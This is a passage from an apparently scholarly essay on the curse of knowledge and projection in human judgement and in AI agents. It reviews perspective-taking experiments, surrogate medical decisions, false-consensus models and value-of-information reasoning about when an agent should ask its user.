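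Coburn, Bernstein and Begeer write that listeners in the task have to adopt the director's perspective. Rubio-Fernández (2017) disputes that the task reliably tests whether people use their understanding of other minds. A listener can get every round right by ignoring the closed slots, without considering what the director believes.

A similar error does appear without conversation. Pöppel, Marsella and Kopp (2021), in *Less Egocentric Biases in Unsolicited Theory of Mind When Observing Agents*, showed 242 people a cartoon figure searching its home for a book, which was on one of three shelves. After finding the first shelf empty, the figure had to choose between a nearer and a farther one. The book was on the farther shelf, where some participants could see it. The figure did not know where the book was, so the sensible prediction was that it would try the nearer shelf. Participants who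 could see the book were less likely to let its location influence their prediction when the farther shelf was a long way off. This fits the stopping rule, because a long detour makes the egocentric prediction implausible and people have to look for another. It would also fit a theory in which people simply use the detour as a good clue to what the figure will do.

### Weighing both views at once

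Heller, Parisien and Stevenson proposed in 2016 that listeners consider their own view and the speaker's at the same time. In their model, the probability that a listener takes an object to be the one the speaker means is a weighted average:

probability = *w* × probability from own view + (1 − *w*) × probability from speaker's view

The formula has the same form as the one Camerer and colleagues used for earnings forecasts. Suppose that from the participant's own view there is a 90% chance that "the small candle" means the hidden one, while from the director's view the chance is zero. With a *w* of 0.5, the hidden candle gets a probability of 45% and the correct one gets 55%. The participant will look at both, hesitate, and sometimes pick the wrong one, as Keysar's participants did. This explanation does not require a stage at which the participant considers only her own view.

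The best argument for this model comes from timing. If people start with their own view, the speaker's view should have the least influence in the first moments after they hear an instruction. The cognitive scientist Robert Hawkins lists four eye-tracking studies in which listeners took the speaker's view into account during those moments. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict sequence in which people first anchor on their own view and then adjust.

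The model also works for speakers. Mozuraitis, Stevenson and Heller, in *Combining Multiple Perspectives in Language Production*, used it to explain why speakers fit their words to what listeners know, but imperfectly. Ryskin (2020) applied it to data from pairs doing a communication task together, and notes that nobody yet knows how people set the weights. This gap is serious because, with a free choice of *w*, the model can fit almost any amount of bias after the fact. It can describe Epley's hurried students by giving them a higher *w*, but it doesn't explain why hurry should raise *w*.

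### Clues, ease and suppression

Listeners in the candle game can see which slots are closed. People estimating how many others know a fact have no such help, and may use a different method. Tullis and Feder favour a theory called *cue utilization*, which says that people estimate what others know from whatever clues are available. These include their own knowledge, and might also include how familiar the question sounds, how obscure the answer is, or what they have seen other people get wrong. Anchoring theorists hold that people always start from their own knowledge, but under cue utilization they may not consult it at all.

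In an earlier test of the theory, 128 people estimated how many others would know the answers to 40 trivia questions. Half had to answer each question first, which took 11.6 seconds on average, and then spent another 2.7 seconds on the estimate. The other half estimated without answering, in 6.1 seconds. That is about half as long as the first group took to answer, so many in the second group had probably not worked out whether they knew the answer. Their estimates were also less closely tied to their own knowledge. If everyone automatically started from what they knew, having to answer first should have made no difference.

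This is good evidence against a simple version of anchoring, but a defender could reply that people often sense whether they know something before they can say it, and that this sense is the anchor.

Another experiment used questions with popular wrong answers, such as which restaurant chain has the most outlets. Many people said McDonald's, but the correct answer at the time was Subway. When people answer a question quickly, they usually take that as a sign that others will know the answer too. Participants stopped doing this once they had learned that their answers to these questions were wrong. People can apparently disregard their own experience when they have a clear reason to distrust it.

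Other psychologists attribute the bias to the effects of knowing an answer. One possibility is failed *inhibition*, in which people cannot fully suppress the answer, so it keeps affecting their judgement. Another is misread *fluency*, the ease with which something comes to mind. The accountant finds "depreciation" easy to understand because she has used the word for years, and she wrongly assumes that the word itself is easy.

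Birch, Brosseau-Liard and colleagues (2017), in *A ‘curse of knowledge’ in the absence of knowledge?*, ran three experiments with 359 students in total and found that misinterpreting fluency was enough to produce the bias. People can overestimate how many others know an answer even when they themselves don't know it. This is hard to explain by anchoring, because someone who can't answer a question should start from "I don't know this" and give a low estimate. It is equally hard to explain by inhibition, since there is no answer to suppress.

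*Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* reports similar evidence from two experiments in which researchers taught children the answers to some factual questions. For the same question, one child might hear a familiar answer and another an unfamiliar one. Only the children who heard familiar answers overestimated how many of their peers would know them. If children overestimated because they had trouble suppressing an answer they knew, the unfamiliar answers should have had the same effect. But an answer's unfamiliarity is also a valid clue that few children know it, so cue utilization explains the result about as well as fluency does.

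Tullis and Feder's first experiment counts against the inhibition explanation in another way. The students relied too much on their own experience in the first round, but in later rounds they reduced their reliance on it faster than it lost its value as a clue. If they had been failing to suppress their own experience, their overreliance on it should have grown as they learned.

### Whether the bias needs another mind

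Most of these theories concern how people think about other people, but a similar bias appears when people recall their own earlier judgments. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union. After learning what had happened, they remembered their estimates as closer to the actual outcomes than they had been.

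In *Reduced egocentric bias when perspective-taking compared with working from rules*, Samuel, Frohnwieser and colleagues (2020) compared people judging what someone else saw with people working out the same thing alone. Participants watched a disc, somewhere between yellow and green, move behind a blue filter, and then picked out on a colour scale how it had looked through the filter. In half of the second experiment, a barrier hid the filtered disc, so participants saw only its true colour and had to work out its filtered colour. The 22 people who did this alone chose colours about one step closer to the true one, on a 24-step scale, than when they could see the filtered disc. Another 23 people judged what a second participant, who could see the disc through the filter, was seeing, and they showed no significant shift.

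Samuel and colleagues had expected the opposite, partly because of experiments with the hidden-object task. In *Why are there limits on theory of mind use?*, from 2010, adults made more errors when they followed instructions from a speaker's perspective than when they followed an arbitrary rule. Samuel and colleagues suggest that their results may differ because they used a real person instead of a figure on a screen, showed one object at a time, and gave participants no spoken descriptions to interpret. Their experiment had too few participants to settle whether thinking about another person reduces or increases the bias.

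There is clearer evidence that people can show the bias without thinking about another person, because they also make errors, though fewer, in the rule version of the hidden-object task. At least part of the curse of knowledge therefore seems to be a general difficulty in disregarding information, which a system with no human-like understanding of minds could in principle also have.

### Predictions that separate the accounts

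Each theory does best with the kind of task its supporters study, and people may well use different methods for candles, sarcasm and trivia. The theories also overlap. All of them allow people to overestimate what others know, and most can accommodate a larger error under time pressure, so finding either in a language model would not show that the model anchors and adjusts. The anchoring account makes five more distinctive predictions about anyone, or anything, that estimates what another person knows:

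1. **Estimates fall at the near edge of the plausible range.** They should be as close to the judge's own view as the judge finds believable. If the judge averages two views, they should be nearer the middle.
2. **Estimates move away from the judge's own view over time.** An early interruption should produce an answer close to that view, and later ones should produce answers farther from it. On the weighting account, the other person's view has an influence from the start.
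3. **Answering the question first makes no difference.** The judge begins with its own answer whether or not anyone asks for it. On the cue account, answering first changes which clues the judge has, and the trivia experiments support this.
4. **A judge who accepts answers more readily makes larger errors in both directions.** Estimates should rise if the judge started too high and fall if it started too low. The rival accounts need an extra assumption to explain this, but the human evidence for it is only the small head-nodding experiment.
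5. **Familiarity without knowledge does not raise estimates.** A question that sounds familiar should have no special effect if the judge cannot answer it. On the fluency account it should raise the estimate, and the results from Birch and colleagues favour fluency.

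## Studies of people who decide for someone else

Most of the experiments so far asked people to judge strangers or characters in stories, and little depended on the answer. An agent is more like a relative who makes medical decisions for a patient too ill to make them. Such a relative, or *surrogate*, usually knows the patient well, cares about getting the decision right, and is instructed to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard ethicists call *substituted judgment*. If people misjudge others only because they don't know them or don't try hard enough, surrogates should predict patients' choices well.

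### How often relatives are right

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* explains that most studies of surrogates use imaginary cases. Patients who need a surrogate can't say what they want at the time, so researchers can't compare their wishes with the surrogate's decision. In one imaginary case, a patient is asked to suppose that a stroke has left them in a coma and unable to breathe without a machine. The patient says which treatments they would want, and the surrogate separately predicts the patient's answers.

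*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies, covering 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' wishes 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

Whether 68% is good depends on how much people's wishes vary, because even a stranger can guess well if nearly everyone wants the same thing. *Do Older Adults Know Their Spouses' End-of-Life Treatment Preferences?* (Moorman, Hauser and Carr, 2007) provides the figures to check this. It uses a survey of 2,750 married couples in which one partner had graduated from a Wisconsin high school in 1957. Both partners imagined having a serious illness with very low chances of survival, and said whether they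 would want to continue all treatment or stop everything that prolonged life. They answered for two versions of the illness, one with a clear mind but severe, constant pain, and one with little pain but limited ability to speak, walk or recognise people. The graduates also predicted their spouses' answers.

| | Severe pain | Cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates who predicted correctly | 74.1% | 87.0% |
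| Correct predictions expected by chance | 68.8% | 85.5% |
| Couples who wanted the same thing | 70.8% | 87.1% |
| Spouses who wanted treatment stopped | 79.9% | 92.5% |

The graduates barely beat chance, and for cognitive impairment they would have done just as well by giving their own answer. The last row shows that a stranger who predicted "stop" for everybody would have been right more often than the spouses were. The couples were nearly all white and mostly in their sixties, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

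### Telling projection from similarity

Surrogates may misjudge what someone wants because they project their own wishes. Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in *Projection in surrogate decisions about life-sustaining medical treatments*, studied 60 college students who predicted a parent's wishes, and 361 elderly outpatients with surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates' predictions were closer to their own wishes than to those of the person they represented, and most of their errors leaned towards what they would want themselves.

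Marks and Arkes (2008), in *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, looked only at surrogates' wrong predictions about seriously ill hospital patients. Of the 144 surrogates who were wrong about whether the patient would want resuscitation, 62.5% had predicted what they themselves wanted for the patient. Of the 294 who were wrong about whether the patient would put longer life before pain relief, 88.4% had done the same.

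These figures suggest projection but don't prove it. Suppose a husband has read that most people would want treatment stopped, and predicts this for his wife without considering what he would want. He will be wrong only if she would want it continued. Like most people, he would probably want it stopped for himself, so his wrong prediction would match his own wish even though he did not project. Correct predictions that match the surrogate's own wish are no better evidence of projection, because couples often want the same thing.

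A better test holds the patient's wish constant and compares surrogates who want different things for themselves. In an invented example, 100 patients all want treatment stopped. Eighty have spouses who would want the same for themselves, and twenty have spouses who would want to continue. The table shows how many spouses would correctly predict "stop" if they did not project their own wishes onto the patient, and how many might do so if they did.

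| | Spouse would also stop (80) | Spouse would continue (20) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spouses do not project | 60 (75%) | 15 (75%) | 75 |
| Spouses project | 72 (90%) | 3 (15%) | 75 |

The gap between 90% and 15% can reveal projection, but overall accuracy can't, because it is the same in both rows. Real similarity between spouses explains why one column has eighty couples and the other has twenty, but not why spouses in the second column would be so much worse at predicting the same wish.

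The example also shows why people might reasonably project. Doing so gives the right answer for most couples, although 17 of the 25 wrong predictions are for the twenty patients whose spouses want something different. Fagerlin and colleagues found that projecting led to correct predictions more often than predicting that the patient's wishes differ from the surrogate's.

Even this test can mislead, because people sometimes misreport their own wishes. Suppose a man who wants treatment stopped says "continue" by mistake. If his wife would want treatment stopped for herself and correctly predicts "stop" for him, she will appear to be projecting. Moorman and colleagues therefore used each person's answers to both scenarios to estimate an underlying wish. The graduates' underlying wishes had an estimated correlation of 0.85 with what they said they wanted for themselves and 0.74 with what they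 said their spouses wanted, so their predictions for their spouses reflected their own wishes almost as closely as their answers for themselves did.

Moorman and colleagues concluded that the predictions depended more on the graduates' wishes than on their spouses'. That may be too strong, because in the comparison they describe, a model that gave both wishes equal weight fitted better than one that let the weights differ. This seems to show only that the graduates' own wishes mattered about as much as their spouses'.

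### Reading the patient's own words

In the Wisconsin survey, the graduates relied on their own wishes to the same degree regardless of their sex, whether their spouse had legally appointed them to decide, whether the spouse was seriously ill, and whether the couple had discussed the matter. But couples choose whether to have that discussion, so a survey can't establish its effect.

Ditto and colleagues (2001), in *Advance directives as acts of communication*, ran a randomised trial with 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen. The surrogates predicted the patient's wishes about four treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group did so without help. In the other four groups, the surrogate first read an advance directive, a document in which the patient had set out either their wishes in particular scenarios or their general values. Some patients and surrogates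 also discussed the directive. Neither reading nor discussing it made the predictions significantly more accurate for any scenario or treatment.

The discussions' only effect was to increase the feeling that the surrogate understood, among pairs in which the patient had never written a directive before. *I Wish I Knew*, a later article on couples, cites similar evidence that talking about a patient's wishes only makes surrogates less likely to answer "I don't know". If so, conversation may make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate.

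This result fits poorly with Tullis and Feder's view that people misjudge others mainly because they lack evidence about them. The surrogates had written evidence from the patient and still did no better. Perhaps it was the wrong evidence, since a general statement about dignity may not show whether someone would want a feeding tube. Surrogates may also interpret what they read according to their own wishes. Moorman and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who decide for others first decide for themselves and then allow for differences, which is essentially anchoring and adjustment. They also cite interviews in which some surrogates knew they were assuming the patient was like them, and preferred this to relying on conversations or living wills.

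Better conversations might help. Moorman and colleagues mention one successful programme, in which a health professional led the discussion with patients about to have major surgery. These patients can talk about a particular operation and its likely complications, whereas healthy people have to imagine an illness.

### What people want and what they know

All these studies concern what a person wants, not what the person knows. A wife who wrongly assumes that her husband would want treatment stopped, because she would, is projecting her own preference. Her error is not the curse of knowledge, because she has no information that he lacks. The studies show only that familiarity and good will do not remove projection. They don't show whether Dana's sister, who loves her and is an accountant, would overestimate how much Dana understands about depreciation. The trivia experiments are better evidence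 on that question, although they involved strangers.

*Whose informational needs are considered?* (Bar-Tal, Barnoy and Zisser, 2005) studied 98 married couples in Israel in which one partner had cancer. It examined how accurately each partner judged how much the other knew, and wanted to know, about the disease. According to Moorman and colleagues, the women relied more on their own preferences than the men did, and also believed they knew more about the illness. They speculate that the women mistook their knowledge of cancer for knowledge of what was best for their husbands. An AI agent with a lot of information about tax could make a similar mistake when judging what is best for Dana.

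### AI systems that predict patients' wishes

If a stranger who predicts "stop" for everyone can predict more accurately than a spouse, a statistical model might do better still. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts that Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed such a model in 2014. Their *patient preference predictor* would use large surveys to link people's treatment wishes to characteristics such as age, sex, education and religion, and estimate what an incapacitated patient with those characteristics would most likely want.

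Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025), in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, cite a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 respondents said they would want doctors to use such a tool if a car accident left them unable to decide for themselves. Ethicists have been less keen, and the 16 publications that Refolo and colleagues reviewed contain more arguments against AI predictors than for them. A common objection is that a prediction based on someone's age and religion, even a correct one, ignores the person's own reasons.

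Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing a language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material from the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts and health records. The model would advise relatives and doctors rather than replace them.

Starke and Jox worried that such a model could fall back on the most common view in its original training data, even when the patient held the opposite view. This would resemble a surrogate's projection, but the model would replace the patient's wishes with the majority's rather than with a relative's own. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues reply that this is a technical problem, because developers can choose how strongly the patient's material changes the model. They accept that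 only experiments can show whether this works, and quote another commentator's advice to build the models and find out.

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised predictor is unnecessary if the patient's emails contain a clear statement about treatment, and unhelpful if they contain nothing relevant. The family should read a clear statement directly, with its date and context, because fine-tuning doesn't preserve whether the patient was joking or wrote it twenty years ago. Without relevant emails, the model will fill the gap with patterns from other people and present the result in the patient's style. Marchegiani would instead have an AI system find the patient's relevant statements and show them to the family word for word.

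The second half of this argument is stronger, since families may well trust a guess more if it sounds like the patient. The first half assumes that relatives will draw the right conclusion from the patient's words, but the surrogates in Ditto's trial did not become more accurate after reading a directive. A retrieval system would still give families better reasons for their decision, which matters to Marchegiani as much as accuracy does. But neither system can recover wishes that nobody recorded. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that medical records often contain too little about the preferences of marginalised patients.

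In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and his colleagues used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey of ageing to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. They trained one model on demographic data, one on the sort of data found in health records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted the participants' choices more accurately than their partners did, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. The comparison with partners is more informative than the 70.6%, which depends partly on how many participants wanted resuscitation.

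In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested a language model, GPT-4, on 50 synthetic patients. They generated the patients' answers from real choices by people with a history of cancer. Each choice was between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on health, and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted another 20 with about 70% accuracy. In a separate test, its accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off.

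A second experiment, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, used 605 synthetic kidney patients whose preferences varied more. GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. Its average stated confidence stayed close to its accuracy, between 75 and 80 out of 100. Newer models may do better, but synthetic patients are probably easier to predict than real ones, because a statistical formula produced their choices.

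Overall accuracy can't settle Starke and Jox's objection, for the same reason that it couldn't reveal projection in the 100 couples. A model that always predicted the most common wish could score well while being wrong about every patient who wanted something else. To find out whether a model has learned about the individual, researchers would have to report its accuracy separately for patients with unusual wishes.

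## Formal models of using one's own knowledge to judge another's

Projection can be a sensible way to reason, as it was for most of the 100 invented couples, but psychologists long overlooked this. They called people's tendency to think that their own choices are common the *false consensus effect*, as though it were simply an error. In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that people who ignored their own answers when guessing other people's would usually guess worse. His argument applies to judges who are fairly typical of the people they are judging, which language models are not.

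### One's own answer as a sample of one

In the classic demonstration of false consensus, Ross, Greene and House asked students at Stanford in 1977 to walk around campus wearing a large sign that read "Repent!" Dawes (1999) recounts in *A message from psychologists to economists* that the students who agreed estimated that about 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 29%. At least one group must have been wrong, and psychologists took this as proof of bias.

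Dawes compared the students to two people guessing how many of the chips in a bag are blue, after each has drawn one chip. Someone who drew a blue chip should give a higher estimate than someone who drew a red one. If they could learn nothing from one chip, they could learn nothing from a second, or from 100,000. A student's own decision about the sign is likewise a sample of one from the students at Stanford.

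Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give a simple rule, taken from Dawes, for how much such a sample should count. If every mix of chips is equally likely at the start, and *k* of the *n* chips drawn are blue, the best estimate of the share of blue chips is:

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

This gives 50% before anyone draws, 67% after one blue chip and 33% after one red chip. The gap between 67% and 33% is about as large as the gap between the two groups at Stanford, so perfect reasoners with no other information would have disagreed by about as much. But the students surely had other information about their fellow students, which should have brought their estimates closer together.

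Some of Dawes's colleagues accepted his reasoning only for tiny groups, where one person's answer makes up a large part of the total. Dawes replied that group size doesn't matter, because one's own answer is evidence about the others' answers even when it barely affects the total. He also cited a study in which students in Oregon guessed how most Berkeley students had answered a personality test. Their guesses were quite accurate when they expected the majority to agree with them, but no better than chance when they expected it to disagree.

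Still, people seem to project too much. The behavioural science blog Data Colada describes a study in which 42% of shoppers had bought laundry detergent. Buyers guessed that 69% of other people had bought it, and non-buyers guessed 29%. This 40-point gap is larger than the rule allows even for someone who knows nothing else about shoppers.

Krueger and Clement tested this more carefully by asking 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality test, such as "I like poetry", and then what percentage of adults would agree. The students overestimated agreement more for statements they themselves agreed with. Warning them about the bias didn't help, and neither did showing them the correct percentage after each estimate. Yet the students would have done even worse without projection. Their estimates correlated only weakly with the true percentages (0.07), and this correlation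 almost disappeared when Krueger and Clement statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

In another experiment, they told students that 20 randomly chosen participants in the Stanford study had all agreed to wear the sign. With that much evidence, a student's own answer should change the estimate by less than five points. But students who would have worn the sign themselves still gave estimates 15 points higher than students who would not.

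How much people should project also depends on whom they are judging. Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, asked people to predict the attitudes of their spouse, their peers at graduate school, or the average married American consumer. Of those judging spouses, 24% relied too much on their own attitudes, compared with 16% of those judging peers and 63% of those judging consumers. Dawes explains that Hoch's MBA students tended to answer the opposite way from consumers, so their own views misled them. People don't seem to allow for how unusual their own views are. In Krueger and Clement's first experiment, students with unusual answers projected just as much as students with typical ones.

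### A judge who knows nearly everything

The same reasoning applies to knowledge. Suppose that half of all facts are common, known by 80% of people, and half are rare, known by 20%. Someone who cannot tell which kind a fact is should estimate that 50% of people know it.

Now suppose that a typical person finds that she knows the fact. She had an 80% chance of knowing it if it was common and a 20% chance if it was rare, so:

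chance that it is common = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 80%

expected share of people who know it = 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%

If she doesn't know the fact, the same calculation gives 32%. Since she knows half of all facts, her estimates average 50%, which is correct. So a typical person can project without, on average, overestimating what others know.

This is also why the trivia experiments by Tullis and Feder are good evidence of a real error. Their students knew many of the answers only because the experimenters had just shown them. Being shown an answer is no sign that other people know it, so it should not have raised the students' average estimate.

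A language model's position is different again. Suppose it knows 99% of the common facts and 95% of the rare ones. When it finds that it knows a fact:

chance that it is common = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.95) = 51%

expected share of people who know it = 0.51 × 80% + 0.49 × 20% = about 51%

| | Typical person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of knowing a common fact | 80% | 99% |
| Chance of knowing a rare fact | 20% | 95% |
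| Right estimate when the judge knows the fact | 68% | 51% |
| Right estimate when the judge does not | 32% | 30% |

The typical person is four times as likely to know a common fact as a rare one, so a person who knows a fact has good evidence that it is common. The model is almost equally likely to know either, so knowing a fact gives it almost no evidence about whether people know it. Not knowing a fact is as informative for the model as for a person, but this rarely helps because the model knows 97% of the facts.

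If the model projects as a typical person should, and answers 68% whenever it knows a fact, it will be about 17 points too high on average. It would do better not to project and to answer 50% every time, which is always off by 30 points. Projection reduces a typical person's root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight, from 30 points to 24, but it increases the model's from 30 to 34.

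These figures depend heavily on how many rare facts the model knows. If it knew only half of them, the right estimate for a fact it knew would be 60%, and projecting its own knowledge as people do would raise that estimate by only 8 points. The next section looks at how often real models can answer questions that people find hard.

The example also treats knowledge as all or nothing. A model might know both kinds of fact but be more confident about the common ones, perhaps because they appear more often in its training text. If it were sure of 90% of common facts and 45% of rare ones, then being sure of a fact should move its estimate to 60%. Its confidence would then be a better basis for projection than the mere fact that it knows the answer.

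A more serious objection is that a model may not need to project its own knowledge onto others. Its training text includes exam results, surveys, glossaries and many questions from beginners. If it can tell from these that few people understand "depreciation", it should answer 20% whether or not it understands the word. Krueger and Clement's rule supports this objection, because one's own answer should count for very little when there is plenty of evidence about other people.

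So the 17 points are a prediction about a model that projects like a person, and only experiments can show whether any real model does. Having good evidence doesn't guarantee using it, as the students who heard about 20 unanimous strangers showed. Even if an agent knew exactly how many people understand depreciation, it would still be unsure whether Dana does.

### What an uninformed choice reveals

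Overestimating what Dana knows can also lead an agent to misjudge what she wants. Economists infer people's preferences from their choices and call them *revealed preferences*. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many AI systems infer preferences in much the same way, though they usually allow for some random error in people's choices. But ignorance causes systematic errors, since someone who has never heard of the better option will fail to choose it every time.

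Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that infers what people want and what they believe at the same time. In one example, someone takes the longer of two routes to a vegetarian café. They may have been avoiding the temptation of a donut shop on the short route. Or they may have wanted noodles, not known that the noodle shop was closed, and settled for the café.

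The program considers many possible people, each with particular tastes, beliefs, susceptibility to temptation and tendency to make random errors. It works out how likely each of them would be to take the observed route, and then applies Bayes's rule:

probability of this kind of person, given the route ∝ probability of the route, given this kind of person × prior probability of this kind of person

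The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The program can consider more than one explanation. The person's route is evidence that they like noodles if they probably thought the noodle shop was open, but it isn't evidence either way if they knew the shop was closed.

Evans and colleagues asked 71 people to explain either this route or a similar one that ended at a donut shop. For each route, people's three most common explanations were also the three the program rated highest, and they included false beliefs. This suggests that people can take ignorance into account when a story makes it easy to imagine. The agreement is weaker evidence that the program is right, because human judges may also misjudge what others know. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the field needs a better standard than human judgement.

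The same method applies to Dana's flour order. Suppose she orders from supplier A, although supplier B sells flour too. The agent initially thinks she would be equally likely to prefer A or B if she compared them. If she knows about B, she has a 90% chance of ordering from the supplier she prefers and a 10% chance of ordering from the other. If she doesn't know about B, she always orders from A.

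An overconfident agent takes it for granted that she knows about B. After seeing an order from A, it calculates:

chance that she prefers A = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

A more careful agent thinks there is only a 30% chance that she knows about B. It has to include the 70% chance that she had no choice to make:

chance of ordering from A if she would prefer A = 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.97

chance of ordering from A if she would prefer B = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73

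chance that she prefers A = 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.73) = 57%

The order is weak evidence of Dana's preference because she would probably have placed it whichever supplier she preferred. It also lowers the chance that she knows about B from 30% to 18%.

Further orders of A widen the gap between the agents' estimates. If each order is a separate decision, after three orders the overconfident agent is 99.9% sure that Dana prefers A, while the careful agent is still at 57%. After ten orders the careful agent falls to 53%. Even if Dana preferred A, she would probably have tried B by then if she knew about it, so her repeated orders of A are evidence that she has never heard of B.

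Both agents rely on assumptions that could be wrong, such as that Dana's chance of knowing about B doesn't depend on whether she would like it. Someone who would prefer B, perhaps because she cares a lot about price, may be more likely to have looked for it. If preferring B raised Dana's chance of knowing about it from 30% to 60%, one order from A would make it 68% likely that she prefers A.

The even starting odds are another assumption, and an agent could easily replace them with its own opinion of the suppliers. In *Conditional Projection*, Orhun and Urminsky study how people use their own opinions in a similar way when they already know what someone else chose. For example, an Obama supporter may know that her colleague prefers McCain, but her own opinion of the candidates may affect how much she thinks he dislikes Obama.

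Dana may also find out about B, and her orders after that would be better evidence of what she wants than her earlier ones. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study how to infer preferences from someone who is still learning to choose well in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They prove that some methods work under certain conditions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

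### When an agent should ask

An agent that isn't sure what Dana wants can ask her, but answering takes up her time. Decision theorists weigh the benefit of asking against this burden using the *value of information*, which is how much better a decision is likely to turn out with the information than without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this measure to language model agents. Their agent asks a question only if the value of the answer outweighs the burden of answering it.

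Suppose that ordering from the wrong supplier costs Dana 200, that a question costs her 30 in time and annoyance, and that her answer settles the matter. Without asking, both agents would order from A, and each can calculate how much it expects Dana to lose:

overconfident agent: 10% × 200 = 20

careful agent: 43% × 200 = 86

The overconfident agent stays silent because it expects silence to cost Dana 20 on average, less than the 30 a question would cost. The careful agent expects silence to cost her 86, so it asks. If the careful agent is right about the probabilities, the overconfident agent's silence costs Dana 56 more on average than a question would have, although that agent believes it has saved her 10.

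With these costs, an agent should ask whenever it has more than a 15% chance of being wrong, so it should stay silent only if it is at least 93% sure that Dana knows about B. A moderate overestimate of her knowledge therefore does no harm here. An agent that put the chance that she knows at 47% instead of 30% would expect silence to cost 75 and would still ask. The harm comes from not considering that she might not know. When less is at stake, the same overestimate can matter too. If a wrong order cost only 75, the agent with the 47% estimate would expect to lose 28 by staying silent and would not ask, while an agent with the 30% estimate would expect to lose 32 and would ask.

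Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each task. In the medical task, where a right answer was worth ten times as much as in an animal guessing game, it kept asking questions for several rounds after a rule based only on confidence had stopped. But when the penalty for each question was highest, it scored −0.96 in a combined version of the two tasks, where asking nothing would have scored 0.

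The method can't correct a bad estimate of what the user knows or wants. Dong and colleagues get their probabilities from the language model itself, which were less accurate for medical diagnoses than for animals. Dana's overconfident agent followed the rule exactly and went wrong only because it started from the wrong probability.

A test can avoid this problem by measuring the value of a question independently of the agent. In *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), an agent plans from written records, while a human operator has information that the records leave out. For each missing fact, a program calculates how much worse the plan could turn out if that fact stayed unknown. The researchers can then tell when an agent has failed to ask an important question, even if the agent saw nothing to ask about.

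The calculation for Dana also assumes that her answer is right. *CAPTURE* (2026), which studies how agents handle apparent changes in a user's preferences, adds the chance of a wrong answer to the cost of the question. If one in five of Dana's answers were wrong, asking would cost 30 + 20% × 200 = 70, still less than 86. Asking would not be worthwhile if more than 28% of her answers were wrong.

How often she is wrong depends partly on how the agent asks. If it writes "Shall I order from A as usual?", Dana will say yes whether or not she would prefer B, because she doesn't know that B exists. The agent has spent 30 on a question and learned nothing. A useful question would tell her about B and how its flour compares with A's, but an agent that assumes she already knows this has no reason to include it.

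Some mistakes are easy to fix afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares asking first with acting and letting the user correct the result. When simulated users could make corrections, the agent often did better by acting immediately. On household tasks without such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask them, which satisfied 44%.

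This is a good reason not to ask Dana about every sack, but it doesn't help with supplier B. The simulated users knew what they wanted and could tell when an answer didn't match it. Dana would notice if the agent ordered cake flour instead of bread flour. But if it orders from A when she would have preferred B, the delivery looks like any other, so she sees nothing to correct. An agent that relies on corrections is therefore most likely to fail when its principal doesn't know about the alternatives.

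Developers also can't assume that agents will recognize when they need to ask a question if they have more time to think. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked fewer questions when set to a higher reasoning effort. The models seemed to use the extra effort to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they needed to ask.

An agent could also make the opposite mistake and assume that Dana has never heard of any alternative. It would then ask too often, though each unnecessary question does little harm in this example. If Dana knows about B, asking causes a loss of 30 to avoid an expected loss of 20, a net loss of 10. But these losses add up when an agent makes many decisions a day, and the loss from each question may not stay at 30. Dong and colleagues assign the same loss to every question and acknowledge that the real burden on people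 is more complicated. The twentieth question of the day will probably annoy Dana more than the first, and she may answer it without reading it properly.

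## Experiments on how well language models judge what people know

People tend to judge what others know by what they know themselves. A language model that did the same would badly overestimate what others know, because it knows so much that most people don't. To test whether models do this, researchers have mostly used exams, where students' results show how hard each question is. A few have asked models to estimate what one particular person knows, which is closer to what Dana's agent has to do.

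### Rating exam questions

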